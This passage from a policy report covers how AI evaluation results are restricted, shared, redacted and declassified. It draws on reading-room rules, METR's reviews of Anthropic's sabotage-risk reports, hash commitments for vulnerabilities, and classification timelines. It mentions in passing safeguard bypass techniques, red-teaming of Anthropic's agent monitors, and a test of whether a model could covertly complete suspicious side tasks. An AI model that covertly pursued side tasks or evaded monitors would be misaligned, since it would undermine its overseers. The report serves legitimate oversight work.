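| Anyone, online | Technical details such as wind speed and safety systems, and whether an address may lie in a danger zone | None |
| Anyone, in a federal reading room | Full analyses for up to 10 facilities a month, anywhere in the country | Photo identification, a signature and a signed statement that they are within the limit |
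| People who live or work nearby | Full analyses for every facility that could affect their local planning district | Proof of where they live or work, if they use a federal reading room |
| Government officials | Electronic copies | Official use only |
| Qualified researchers | Full analyses, including the names of facilities | No passing them on |

Visitors to the reading rooms can read paper copies but cannot remove or mechanically reproduce them. The rules required at least 50 rooms, and the government set up 55. The EPA put online only the details that posed "the least serious criminal risk."

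The rules protect the national collection more than any single fact in it. A local official may tell residents what an analysis found, but not in the format of the original plan or the EPA's database. Officials and qualified researchers can face criminal penalties for publishing a national ranking of facilities. At 10 facilities a month, one person would need ten years to read the analyses for 1,200.

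The limit is easy to evade, however, because it relies on each visitor's signed statement. Federal reading rooms do not index their sign-in sheets by name except as privacy law permits. Someone willing to lie and travel could in principle visit all 55 rooms in a month and read 550 analyses.

The system also requires little work and apparently gets little use. EPA's *Proposed Information Collection Request; Comment Request; Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2025) estimates 377 respondents and 665 hours of work a year, counting state and local agencies as well as the public. Perhaps few people want to read the analyses, or the trip deters them.

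An AI institute could use a similar limit to stop one reader from collecting weaknesses in dozens of models, but the limit would not help if a single transcript contained a complete method of attack. The rules on local access are more useful, because they give people a right to information about the risks they face. Much as a resident types in an address, a hospital could ask an institute whether a model had broken into software the hospital uses, without learning what else the model had broken into.

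The rules predate phones with good cameras, so a modern reading room would have to collect visitors' phones. The rules also let people read analyses without giving a reason, which would be too permissive for the most hazardous parts of an evaluation.

### Sharing between national institutes

In 2024, the British and American AI institutes signed a memorandum of understanding, under which the British institute shared its test results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pistillo and Stix want institutes to go further and alert one another whenever a model shows a worrying precursor of a dangerous capability.

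Such exchanges usually depend on originator control, which means that a recipient cannot pass information on without the consent of whoever produced it. The agreement between the EU and the UK on classified information, for example, requires prior written consent, and requires each side to protect the other's information to the same standard as its own information at the equivalent classification level. An institute is more willing to share a report if it has a say in who else receives it.

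The originator can also consent to sharing in advance. American agencies mark some documents "REL TO," followed by the countries or organizations that may receive them. Pistillo and Stix imagine a "REL TO AISI" marking for cleared staff at AI institutes who need the information. This would save time, but each institute would still need adequate security and a legal duty to obey the marking.

Originator control becomes cumbersome when a report has several originators. Suppose a developer gives test results to the British institute, which adds its own findings and sends the report to the American institute. If a Japanese institute then asks the Americans for a copy, both the developer and the British may have to agree. Either may take months to answer or may no longer exist. Sharing agreements should therefore set a deadline for replies, name someone to decide if an originator no longer exists,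 and allow a warning without consent when harm is imminent.

The institutes already have a network with ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. The network completed its first guidance on evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Common methods help institutes interpret each other's results, but members still need separate arrangements for exchanging restricted ones.

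### Sharing between competing developers

A technique that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat a rival's too, so developers have good reason to warn one another. But exchanging evaluation scores could set off the competitive race that worried Shevlane and colleagues.

A national institute can act as an intermediary between AI developers because it does not compete with them. It can collect reports of weaknesses, remove the developers' names and warn everyone affected. But there are so few leading developers that a rival may easily guess whose model was involved.

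If a rival needs the details, the holder should give them only to a few named safety engineers who do not plan products. This reduces the risk, but the engineers could still pass knowledge to product planners without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies may spread knowledge between them in the same way. The sharing agreement should cover only the weakness and its repair, to protect trade secrets and because competition law limits what rivals may tell each other about their plans.

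### Reporting to government before and after safeguards

Developers can test a version of a model that refuses nothing, or the version customers will use, which has refusals and filters. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should have to report both results to approved government bodies, because either one alone can mislead.

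If a model lacks dangerous capabilities and refuses dangerous requests, it is probably safe to release, even with open weights. If it lacks the capabilities but refuses poorly, release may still be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before it builds a stronger model. A dangerous model that refuses reliably may be suitable for a controlled online service if nobody can steal the weights. A dangerous model that refuses poorly should not be released in any form until its safeguards improve.

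Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models rarely refused. They measured how often each model complied using 39 questions that were more openly dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75 percent on ability, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent.

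The conclusion depends on where a government sets the limit. If scores above 60 percent are unacceptable, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release. If scores up to 80 percent are acceptable, all four models might have been suitable. The models are now old and the test was small, but the results show how much the ability score leaves out.

The two results are also more hazardous together, because an attacker could learn from them which public model is both capable and poorly guarded, and a thief could learn whose weights are worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues therefore propose that developers send detailed methods and results confidentially to an AI institute, which would write a public summary. They also want government testers to have access to the version without safeguards, under strict security.

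One objection is that building such a version just for this purpose gives thieves another target. The added risk is smaller when a developer already makes one for its own tests. Another objection is that one convincing argument for safety should be enough, because it hardly matters whether a model refuses if it cannot do anything dangerous. Bowen and colleagues reply that the second result helps governments prepare for stronger models and for safeguards that fail. They accept that their proposal does little about models that deceive their testers.

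Developers may also be less candid with a body that can punish them. The EU AI Office both receives information and enforces the law. Pistillo and Stix suggest separating the staff who do these two jobs, or protecting companies that report in good faith, as EU money-laundering law does. That protection should cover only the act of reporting. Otherwise a developer could report a serious hazard, release the model anyway and claim immunity.

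### Three requests for the same result

Suppose a government institute discovers that a publicly available model gives novices useful help with a hazardous laboratory task once someone bypasses its safeguards. The institute's report contains scores, transcripts, test methods and the bypass technique, which the developer has not yet blocked. A rival developer, a university biologist and a foreign AI institute all ask for the full report, though none of them needs all of it.

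The rival wants to know whether its own model has the same weakness. The institute can find out by trying the technique on the rival's model. If the technique fails, the rival needs nothing more. If it works, the institute asks the first developer's permission to share it with two of the rival's safety engineers under a confidentiality agreement. Their access ends once they have repaired the weakness.

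To judge whether the model's advice would work in a real laboratory, the biologist needs the tasks and a sample of transcripts, but not the technique. The expertise that makes the biologist's review valuable would also help a dishonest reviewer fill in whatever the model left out. The institute therefore vets the biologist, keeps the sample small and provides a supervised room for several days. Before the biologist publishes an opinion of the test, the institute may remove hazardous details but not criticism.

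A foreign institute that wants to repeat a test needs the scores, tasks and most of the methods. It vets its own staff under an agreement between the two governments and reads the material in a secure remote environment. It may not give the material to its country's developers or intelligence services without consent. The sending institute can do little to enforce this except refuse to share next time. It should therefore withhold any technique that the developer has not yet blocked, unless the test cannot be repeated without it.

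These arrangements could still fail if the biologist, who has seen the transcripts, later consulted for the rival, whose engineers may know the technique. The institute should ask readers to report such changes while their agreements last, and should check each new request against what the requester and their colleagues have already seen.

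## Telling the public what has been withheld

Most people will never see a restricted result, so they depend on what its holder publishes about it. A blacked-out page with no explanation gives them little reason to trust the conclusion. The holder can describe the withheld material in general terms without releasing anything hazardous.

### A notice for a restricted result

A public notice should state the claim, the type of test, its limits, the categories of information withheld, the reason for withholding them and the date of the next review. The following example is a possible notice for the invented model that completed all but one stage of a simulated intrusion.

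| Part of the notice | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model fell just short of our threshold for carrying out an intrusion without human help |
| Type of test | Twenty attempts on a practice network, with extra tools and training |
| Limits | We used one network with no human defenders, and better elicitation might have taken the model further |
| Categories withheld | Tasks, transcripts, elicitation methods and details of any unrepaired weakness |
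| Reason | The tasks would be spoiled as a test, and the other material could help an attacker |
| Next review | June 1, 2027 |

The claim is narrow enough for someone to disprove, unlike a statement that the model is safe. The developer would list "any unrepaired weakness" for every cyber test, even if the test found none. The reason identifies the kind of harm without revealing the technique. "Public safety" alone would be too vague a reason, because it could cover anything from a working attack to an awkward finding.

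The notice should also say who outside the company has read the full report and whether they agree with the claim.

### What a reader needs to judge the claim

The STREAM standard is a good checklist for the rest of the public report. McCaslin and colleagues took comments from 23 experts and settled on 28 criteria in six groups. A model report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The team expects that extending the standard from chemistry and biology to cybersecurity would be fairly easy.

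| Group | What the reader needs | What may have to stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, the scores that would settle the question, and an example task | Hazardous details in the example |
| Test construction and grading | Number and format of questions, source of the answer key, graders' qualifications and how often they agreed | Parts of the instructions to an automated grader, and graders' identities |
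| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, techniques, tools and limits on computing | Ways around safeguards, and some techniques |
| Model performance | Average and best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | Usually nothing |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they scored | Usually nothing |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would disprove it, expected progress, time allowed for review, and disagreements | Usually nothing, if the conclusion is general |

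Most of these details would not help an attacker. The conflict with secrecy is mainly over example tasks and elicitation.

STREAM allows a developer to redact most of an example task if enough remains to show how difficult it is. In the standard's invented example, readers can see what kind of answer is required but not the pathogen or the procedure. The redacted answer gives the approximate length of each long passage removed, such as 600 words of protocol. The developer also states that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty, so readers know it is not unusually easy.

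Elicitation methods are harder to redact usefully, so a developer may have to rely on an independent body's attestation. STREAM deducts no points for this, but the attestation is more useful to readers if it gives an expert judgment, such as "we read the methods and found them as strong as any we know", than if it only confirms that the body received the methods.

The public report should include results under other test conditions, even if it withholds the techniques used. One of STREAM's invented models averages 47.3 percent under standard conditions. With additional scaffolding (software that helps the model work through a task), more computing and the best of five answers, it averages 63.7 percent. Under the 60 percent cutoff from STREAM's example report, only the second result would lead to further testing. A developer could publish both figures and describe the extra help only in general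 terms.

The STREAM standard grades only reporting, so a high score does not mean that the test is good or the model is safe. A developer could earn full marks for clearly describing a badly designed test.

### METR's checks on Anthropic's redactions

If a developer redacts its own report, someone independent should compare the public version with the original. METR has done this for Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute to a later catastrophe. For the pilot report in October 2025, METR (2025) saw the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review, received written answers, and interviewed key employees.

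METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, explains how METR judged the five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR considered the nature and scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. It also considered whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether any missing text was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

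Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found these labels broadly appropriate, although it considered one of the four passages commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the public safety label. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would not greatly improve the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little downside.

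The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, but some information that Anthropic had never put in the report had more. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions, and METR did not review whether each answer should have been public. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed on 4 percent of the tasks. Anthropic had done a basic human check of those tasks, and its fuller explanation led METR to reduce an objection from significant to minor.

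Anthropic also told METR about flaws in an experiment on whether the model could secretly complete suspicious side tasks. The flaws meant the model was probably worse at this than reported, which slightly reassured METR. But they also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. The public would have seen no redaction at either point. Checking redactions can therefore miss information that a developer left out from the start.

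METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch a worrying new capability. METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

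METR could not be sure that the published report would match the draft it had read. METR (2026) reviewed drafts dated February 11 and March 3, and expected the updated public report to be similar in content to the second, though perhaps worded differently. It promised to review the report again if any change materially affected its opinion. METR (2026) made the same promise in May, when it reviewed part of a later Anthropic risk report.

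### How much an outside evaluator may publish

METR was commenting on a report that Anthropic intended to publish. An evaluator who makes new findings while working inside a company needs an agreement about what becomes public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* compares four options.

| Option | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that a review took place | The developer faces no public pressure to fix problems |
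| Statement | The developer's name, and the purpose and dates of the review | People may mistake the fact of a review for a good result |
| Summary report | Scope, access, main findings, limits and recommendations | Readers cannot judge the evidence |
| Detailed report | Methods, specific findings, evidence and unresolved questions as well | It takes longer to check and may expose more sensitive material |

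Under either kind of report, the developer could have a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluator kept control of the text. The evaluator could then state whether anything redacted was important to the conclusions. Without that statement, readers cannot tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or the strongest evidence against the developer.

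The agreement could also include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings. The developer would still have to disclose the review's purpose and dates, so the public would know that it took place. The argument for the clause is that a developer worried about publication may otherwise refuse to admit evaluators, and a private review can still lead to fixes.

But a developer has the strongest motive to use an exit clause when the findings are bad, and readers who know about the clause may infer bad findings from a missing report. An exit clause might be acceptable for a first trial, but a company that has one is poorly placed to tell the public that it is under independent scrutiny. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed reports at least every quarter, with guarantees that developers cannot block the findings.

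In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR gave Anthropic the resulting 26-page report and showed a redacted version to some of its staff. METR (2026) publicly reported that the exercise had found several new vulnerabilities, that some had since been patched, and that none severely undermined the main claims of the Opus 4.6 report. This is a reasonable public summary of findings that could help an attacker, though readers have to accept METR's judgment of how severe the vulnerabilities were.

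METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, discussed the significance of the redactions in their report on the Hugging Face intrusion at OpenAI. But the agreement let OpenAI remove any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. Four developers let METR publish its broader *Frontier Risk Report* without their approval, but that report did not mark every place where supporting context had been removed.

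An evaluator can partly make up for redactions by listing afterwards what was removed. Lucas Sato of METR did this for a report involving OpenAI. The redactions included details of an "assurance checklist," some longer extracts from a model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. A list like this would be more useful in the report itself.

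### Redaction rules in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

The act permits redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

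These rules would support most of the notice described earlier, but they do not require a review date or an independent check. The developer also does not have to send the unredacted document to anyone automatically. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but may struggle to spot an improper redaction from the public version alone.

The permitted grounds still limit what a developer can remove. Of the five passages METR reviewed, the one that was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property would be the hardest to justify removing under SB 53. The developer would have to show that it was a trade secret, although trade secrets can include much valuable business information.

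New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 let developers redact their safety protocols to protect public safety, trade secrets, privacy and legally protected information. But state officials could ask to see a protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers had to keep an unredacted copy while the model was deployed and for five years afterward.

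Amendments in 2026 brought New York's act close to California's, so developers can expect broadly similar grounds for redaction, duties to explain and a five-year retention period in both states. New York's original retention rule suited evaluation results better, because a model may stay in use for longer than five years.

Developers who voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI give the EU AI Office their full model report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. They publish a summary if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and safeguards at a high level, but can omit material that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

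"Sensitive commercial information" is a broader ground for withholding than California's "trade secrets", and the Code does not require signatories to explain each omission from the summary. The Code's advantage is that a regulator can compare the summary with the full report. The Code also requires signatories to keep earlier versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market.

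The best rule would combine California's public explanations with the EU's access for regulators. Third-party audits could add another check. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. An auditor could examine a sample of redactions, including passages the developer had summarized so heavily that nothing needed to be blacked out.

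### Proving later that a document has not changed

A developer might publish a restricted report years later, after quietly correcting a mistake or removing an embarrassing passage. A cryptographic commitment lets readers detect such changes. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string. The same file always produces the same string, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one.

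1. The developer finishes the report and adds a long random string to the file.
2. It runs the file through a public hash function, such as SHA-3.
3. It publishes the resulting hash where outsiders can record the date.
4. It stores the exact file securely.
5. When the restriction ends, it publishes the file, including the random string.
6. Readers compute the hash of the published file and compare it with the original hash.

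If the hashes match, the developer has almost certainly published the original file. With a secure 224-bit hash function, someone would need about 2²²⁴ attempts to find a file that matches a given hash. A dishonest developer could try to prepare two different reports with the same hash, but this would take about 2¹¹² (roughly 5 × 10³³) attempts.

The random string prevents guessing. If an evaluator committed to a file containing only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, anyone could compute the 101 possible hashes and see which one matched. The developer should also commit to each part of a report separately, so that it can later release the scores and prove they are unchanged without releasing the transcripts.

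Anthropic used commitments for undisclosed software vulnerabilities on April 7, 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described some of the flaws the model had found. Because more than 99 percent of its findings were still unpatched, they also published SHA-3 hashes of documents about several of the undisclosed vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. For a flaw reported on the day of the post, the deadline would have been August 20.

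The following month, Anthropic extended the idea to a public ledger. Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list about the site on May 23, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The ledger had 7,349 entries by November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Each entry first shows only a hash and a commitment date. Anthropic adds the status, severity and discovery date once it has reported the flaw, and the name of the software and type of flaw when the disclosure period ends.

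Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to verify an entry. Each hash covers a file in a fixed format, so an accidental space does not produce a false mismatch. The file includes the description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings at the time. Anthropic never removes a hash, even when it withdraws the finding. Otherwise a developer could commit to several contradictory reports and later reveal only the one that proved correct.

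Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and it can be earlier than the date when anyone computed the hash or listed it publicly, so a reader can rely only on the date when an outsider first saw or archived the hash. A commitment also doesn't force a developer to reveal anything on time. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity's early check for the security company VulnCheck, counted ten undisclosed findings already past the stated 90-day period. Garrity found the disclosure policy confusing because it also allowed extensions and broader exceptions.

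A hash also cannot prove that a finding is true. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files behind their hashes could have been empty. The ledger covers findings that outside security firms have confirmed, but also some that Anthropic reported directly, which may be false alarms. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many reported findings duplicated others, even though their hashes were valid.

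A hash also cannot prove that secrecy is justified. A developer could commit to a harmless but embarrassing report, call it hazardous and never release it. A reviewer therefore needs to read the document and confirm publicly that the reason for withholding it is sound and that the file matches the published hash. If drafts change, as those METR reviewed did, this confirmation would also let readers check later which version the reviewer had approved.

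All of this depends on somebody keeping the original file. If a developer deletes it when California's five-year retention period ends, nobody will be able to check anything against the hash.

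## Setting the date or event that ends a restriction

A restriction can end on a fixed date, when a particular event happens, when nobody renews it, or only when someone decides to lift it. All four can work if officials are diligent, but they differ most when the official who restricted a result changes jobs and nobody looks at the file again.

| Design | If nobody does anything | How it tends to go wrong |
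|---|---|---|
| Expiry on a date | The restriction ends | The date was a guess, and comes too early or decades too late |
| Expiry on an event | The restriction ends if the event happens | The event never happens, or only insiders can tell that it has |
| Lapse unless renewed | The restriction ends with the current period | Renewal becomes a habit |
| Restriction until someone acts | The restriction continues | Nobody has a reason to act |

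### Classification: ten years, 25 years and longer

Executive Order 14409 gives no end date for its classified AI assessments, so the general classification rules in the Obama administration's order apply. An official who classifies information must set a specific date or event for declassifying it, based on how long it is likely to stay sensitive. An official who can't settle on an earlier date must choose ten years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. The classification ends automatically when the date or event arrives.

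Tying declassification to an event, such as "when the developer repairs the flaw", can't delay it past 25 years. The exceptions are information that would reveal a human intelligence source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Officials must also declassify anything that stops meeting the standards for classification, whatever date is on the cover, but this depends on someone checking.

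Under a separate rule, the classification of records of permanent historical value ends on December 31 of the 25th year after they were written, even if nobody has reviewed them. Agency heads can exempt nine kinds of information. Two are especially relevant to AI evaluations. The first is information that would help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction, and the second is information that would reveal "current vulnerabilities" of systems relating to national security. A finding about biological weapons might still qualify for the first exemption after 25 years, but a flaw in a model that nobody has run for 20 years would probably not count as current under the second.

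Most exempted records lose their protection after 50 years. Key design concepts and a few extraordinary cases can stay classified for 75 years, or longer if the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) approves. The order prohibits indefinite classification, but it sets no final date for an agency that keeps obtaining approval.

A laboratory can also lengthen a restriction by how it files its records. If it keeps its tests from 2026 to 2030 together as a single block of permanent records, the 25 years are counted from the newest record, so the 2026 tests may stay classified until the end of 2055. Someone who summarizes several classified reports must give the summary the longest period that applies to any of them. Records without permanent historical value may never be declassified, because after 25 years their classification can continue until the agency destroys them. Raw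 transcripts could easily be destroyed while still classified, along with the evidence for the laboratory's past public statements.

If an early date passes and nobody has published the information, the agency can still use the rules for late classification when someone requests it. Officials may nonetheless be reluctant to choose an early date because publication is hard to undo. To reclassify information that the agency has released to the public, the agency head must find that doing so would prevent significant and demonstrable damage, and that the agency can recover the information without drawing undue attention to it, a recovery that would be nearly impossible for a file on the internet.

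### Nuclear data and controlled unclassified information

Restricted Data has no automatic end date and stays restricted until the Department of Energy removes it from the category. The Atomic Energy Act requires the department to review the category continuously and remove data that it can publish without undue risk to the common defense and security. Removing data that mainly concern the military use of nuclear weapons also requires the Defense Department's agreement.

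This default makes some sense for weapon designs, because the physics of a bomb does not change, but less for trivial facts that meet the definition. An AI developer whose test covers nuclear weapons information cannot shorten the restriction by putting an end date on its report.

Federal regulations direct agencies to include a date or event for decontrol on controlled unclassified information (CUI) where feasible. Anyone who lawfully holds the document can then treat it as decontrolled on that date without asking the agency. If the agency uses an event, it must be one that every authorized holder can foresee and verify, and the document must name someone to contact. Without a date or event, an agency is supposed to decontrol CUI as soon as practicable once the information no longer needs protection, but it has no deadline for checking whether it still does.

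Any AI restriction would be better if the people holding the results could verify the event that ends it. For example, a restriction could end "when the developer withdraws the model from its online service", which anyone can check. If it instead ends "when the risk has fallen", two careful readers could disagree about whether that has happened.

The parties to a contract can choose any design. If they set no end date for confidentiality, an evaluator may have to negotiate for permission to publish long after the developer has lost interest in the model.

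### Grid vulnerabilities and secret patents

Critical energy infrastructure information covers the engineering details and weaknesses of the electricity grid. Under the Federal Power Act, information keeps this designation for no more than five years unless the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission or the Energy Secretary specifically redesignates it. They must remove the designation earlier if they determine that nobody could still use the information to impair the grid. The results of an AI evaluation could come under this rule if they revealed a weakness in grid equipment and the government received the details.

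Patent secrecy orders have a shorter period. A government agency that thinks an invention would endanger national security can have the Patent Office keep the application secret and withhold the patent. The statute, published by GovInfo, limits each order to one year, but the Patent Office must renew it each year that the agency says the national interest still requires secrecy, with no limit on the number of renewals. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 35, §181*, an order in force during a war continues for a year after the war ends, and one in force during a presidentially declared emergency continues for six months after it ends. A new tool for eliciting a model's abilities might qualify as an invention, though a test result does not.

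Both rules put the burden on whoever wants to keep the secret. This is better than waiting for someone to ask for release, as long as renewal requires real thought.

### The Frontier Model Forum's two triggers

Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, evaluators may share a specific weakness more widely once the developer patches it or a preset time, such as 12 months, has passed. The patch is a sensible trigger because it removes much of the danger. The time limit allows wider sharing even if the developer never fixes the weakness.

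But the Forum does not say what should happen if the 12 months run out and the weakness can still be exploited. Publishing the details would put pressure on the developer but also help attackers. Software researchers also have to decide whether to publish unfixed flaws, usually with deadlines of a few months, but a vendor can normally issue a patch, while the developer of an open-weight model may be unable to.

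The Forum uses the word "may," which permits wider sharing without requiring it, so the weakness stays private if nobody acts. A company that wants release to happen by default should write that the information *will* go to a named group on a named date unless a particular person stops it.

### One result under every rule

Suppose that a government laboratory finishes a report describing a way past one model's safeguards on December 1, 2026, and the developer repairs the flaw on April 1, 2027. A single report is unlikely to fall under all these rules, so each row assumes that its rule applies and that the restriction began on the date of the report.

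| Rule | Earliest end | If nobody acts after the restriction begins | Latest end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | April 1, 2027, if the official chose the repair as the event | December 1, 2036, under the ten-year default | December 1, 2051 |
| Classification exempted at 25 years | When an official finds that it no longer qualifies | December 31, 2076, in most cases | December 31, 2101, or later with ISCAP's approval |
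| Restricted Data | When the government removes it from the category | Never | No limit |
| CUI | April 1, 2027, if the agency chose the repair as the event | On the marked date or event, otherwise never | No limit |
| Critical energy infrastructure information | When officials find that it can no longer be used to harm the grid | December 1, 2031 | No limit, with repeated redesignation |
| Patent secrecy order | When the agency says that disclosure is no longer harmful | December 1, 2027, outside war or emergency | No limit, with yearly renewal |
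| Forum's suggestion | April 1, 2027, on repair, or December 1, 2027, after 12 months | Never, because sharing is optional | No limit |

Of the rules discussed here, only ordinary classification sets a firm limit on how long a restriction can last. An official who chooses CUI because it seems milder may therefore restrict a report for longer than one who marks it Secret, so a CUI marking needs an end date even more than a Secret marking does.

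These periods are very long compared with the pace of AI development. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos Preview in less than a year, and open-weight models may match a restricted result long before a ten-year classification expires. People in the industry care about much shorter delays. When the White House cut its planned review of new models from 90 days to 30, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the change "a game changer" and said that "every day counts," according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

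A long restriction can still be right for a method that would work with any capable model. For a result about one particular model, officials should rarely need the ten-year default, because they can tie the end to the model's repair or withdrawal and add a date a year or two away as a backstop. INFOdocket's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012) reported that agencies chose ten years or less for 70 percent of their original classification decisions in fiscal year 2011. That figure includes decisions that used the default, so it doesn't show how often officials chose a shorter period.

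### When someone asks for a review

A person who thinks classified information no longer needs protection can request a mandatory declassification review. If the agency refuses and rejects an internal appeal, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence's office and the National Security Council staff.

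Some of those with the best reasons to use this route may be unable to. Intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, accept such requests only from individual US citizens and permanent residents. Neither an AI company nor the UK AI Security Institute could therefore ask the NSA to review the agency's assessment of the company's model, although an American employee of the company could. An agency can also refuse a request if it has reviewed the same information within the past two years, and a developer might release several models in that time.

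Agencies have one year to answer a request and 180 days to answer an internal appeal. If they miss a deadline, the information does not become public, but the requester can appeal to ISCAP. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026), issued on August 17, lets the panel send the case back and give the agency the same amount of time again.

Suppose someone requests the laboratory's report on January 1, 2027, and the agency never replies. The requester appeals a year later, and ISCAP immediately votes to return the case. With 30 days for notification and another year for the agency, the first decision might not be due until the end of January 2029.

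When the National Declassification Center refers an old record to another agency with an interest in it, that agency has a year to decide whether to keep the information classified. If it misses the deadline, its claim to do so ends automatically. A similar rule for AI results would be risky for a method of causing mass casualties, but reasonable for a report about a repaired flaw.

### Backlogs and renewals

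ISCAP decided 14 appeals in fiscal year 2024 and had about 1,200 waiting, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). At that rate, deciding them all would take about 86 years. ISCAP also closed 44 appeals that were withdrawn or did not meet its requirements, and received 34 new ones. Counting these, the queue shrinks by 24 appeals a year and would take about 50 years to clear.

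Delays in declassification are a long-standing problem. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP, 2019) listed its small staff, limited budget and growing backlog among its challenges. On August 31, 2026, the panel released 38 documents dating from 1950 to 1975, according to the Information Security Oversight Office (2026). The release resulted from appeal 2008-026, whose number indicates that someone filed it in 2008.

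Automatic declassification has not solved the problem either. When the current order took effect in 2010, the National Archives had a backlog of more than 400 million pages that were at least 25 years old, according to a report hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) urges the government to release records about the September 11 attacks, some of which are nearing their 25-year deadline. The records include a 7,000-word summary of intelligence that the 9/11 Commission wanted made public. The board exists to promote public access, so its support for release is unsurprising, but the records were still unreleased when it wrote the report.

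AI may help agencies handle the volume of reviews. The State Department has used it to help review diplomatic cables, and had processed 450,000 by June 2024. Other weaknesses are harder to fix with automation. The Information Security Oversight Office found two agencies where officials with the power to classify information had not made a classification or declassification decision in more than a decade. About half of federal agencies had completed and implemented their CUI policies by the end of fiscal year 2024, 14 years after the order that created the program. An agency without a working policy is unlikely to decontrol documents on time.

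Patent secrecy orders are the best test of whether yearly renewal prevents secrets from lasting too long. The figures below come from the Patent Office and appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
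| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

In 2024, agencies rescinded 40 orders, or about one for every 154 in force at the start of the year. New and rescinded orders account for the whole change in the total each year since 2020, so there is no sign that any order ended because an agency failed to renew it, unless the Patent Office counts lapsed orders as rescinded. Although the rule was designed to end secrecy by default, orders have continued almost exactly as if they needed no renewal.

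This is probably because the agency that wanted the secrecy order also decides whether to renew it. Renewal is little burden to the agency, while the inventor bears most of the burden of secrecy. Agencies do rescind some orders, including 77 in 2018. The rest may have been justified, because an old military invention can remain sensitive. Outsiders have little basis for judging, since the government had not released its current criteria for secrecy orders (Federation of American Scientists, 2018).

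An AI institute that adopts yearly renewal should therefore require more than a signature to renew a restriction. The person who wants to continue it could have to explain in writing what has changed since the last review, and convince someone who did not impose the restriction.

### What successful appeals show about over-restriction

The 14 appeals that ISCAP decided in fiscal year 2024 involved 33 documents that agencies had withheld in whole or in part.

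| ISCAP's decision | Documents | Pages in those documents |
|---|---|---|
| Declassified in full | 20 | 140 |
| Declassified in part | 6 | 258 |
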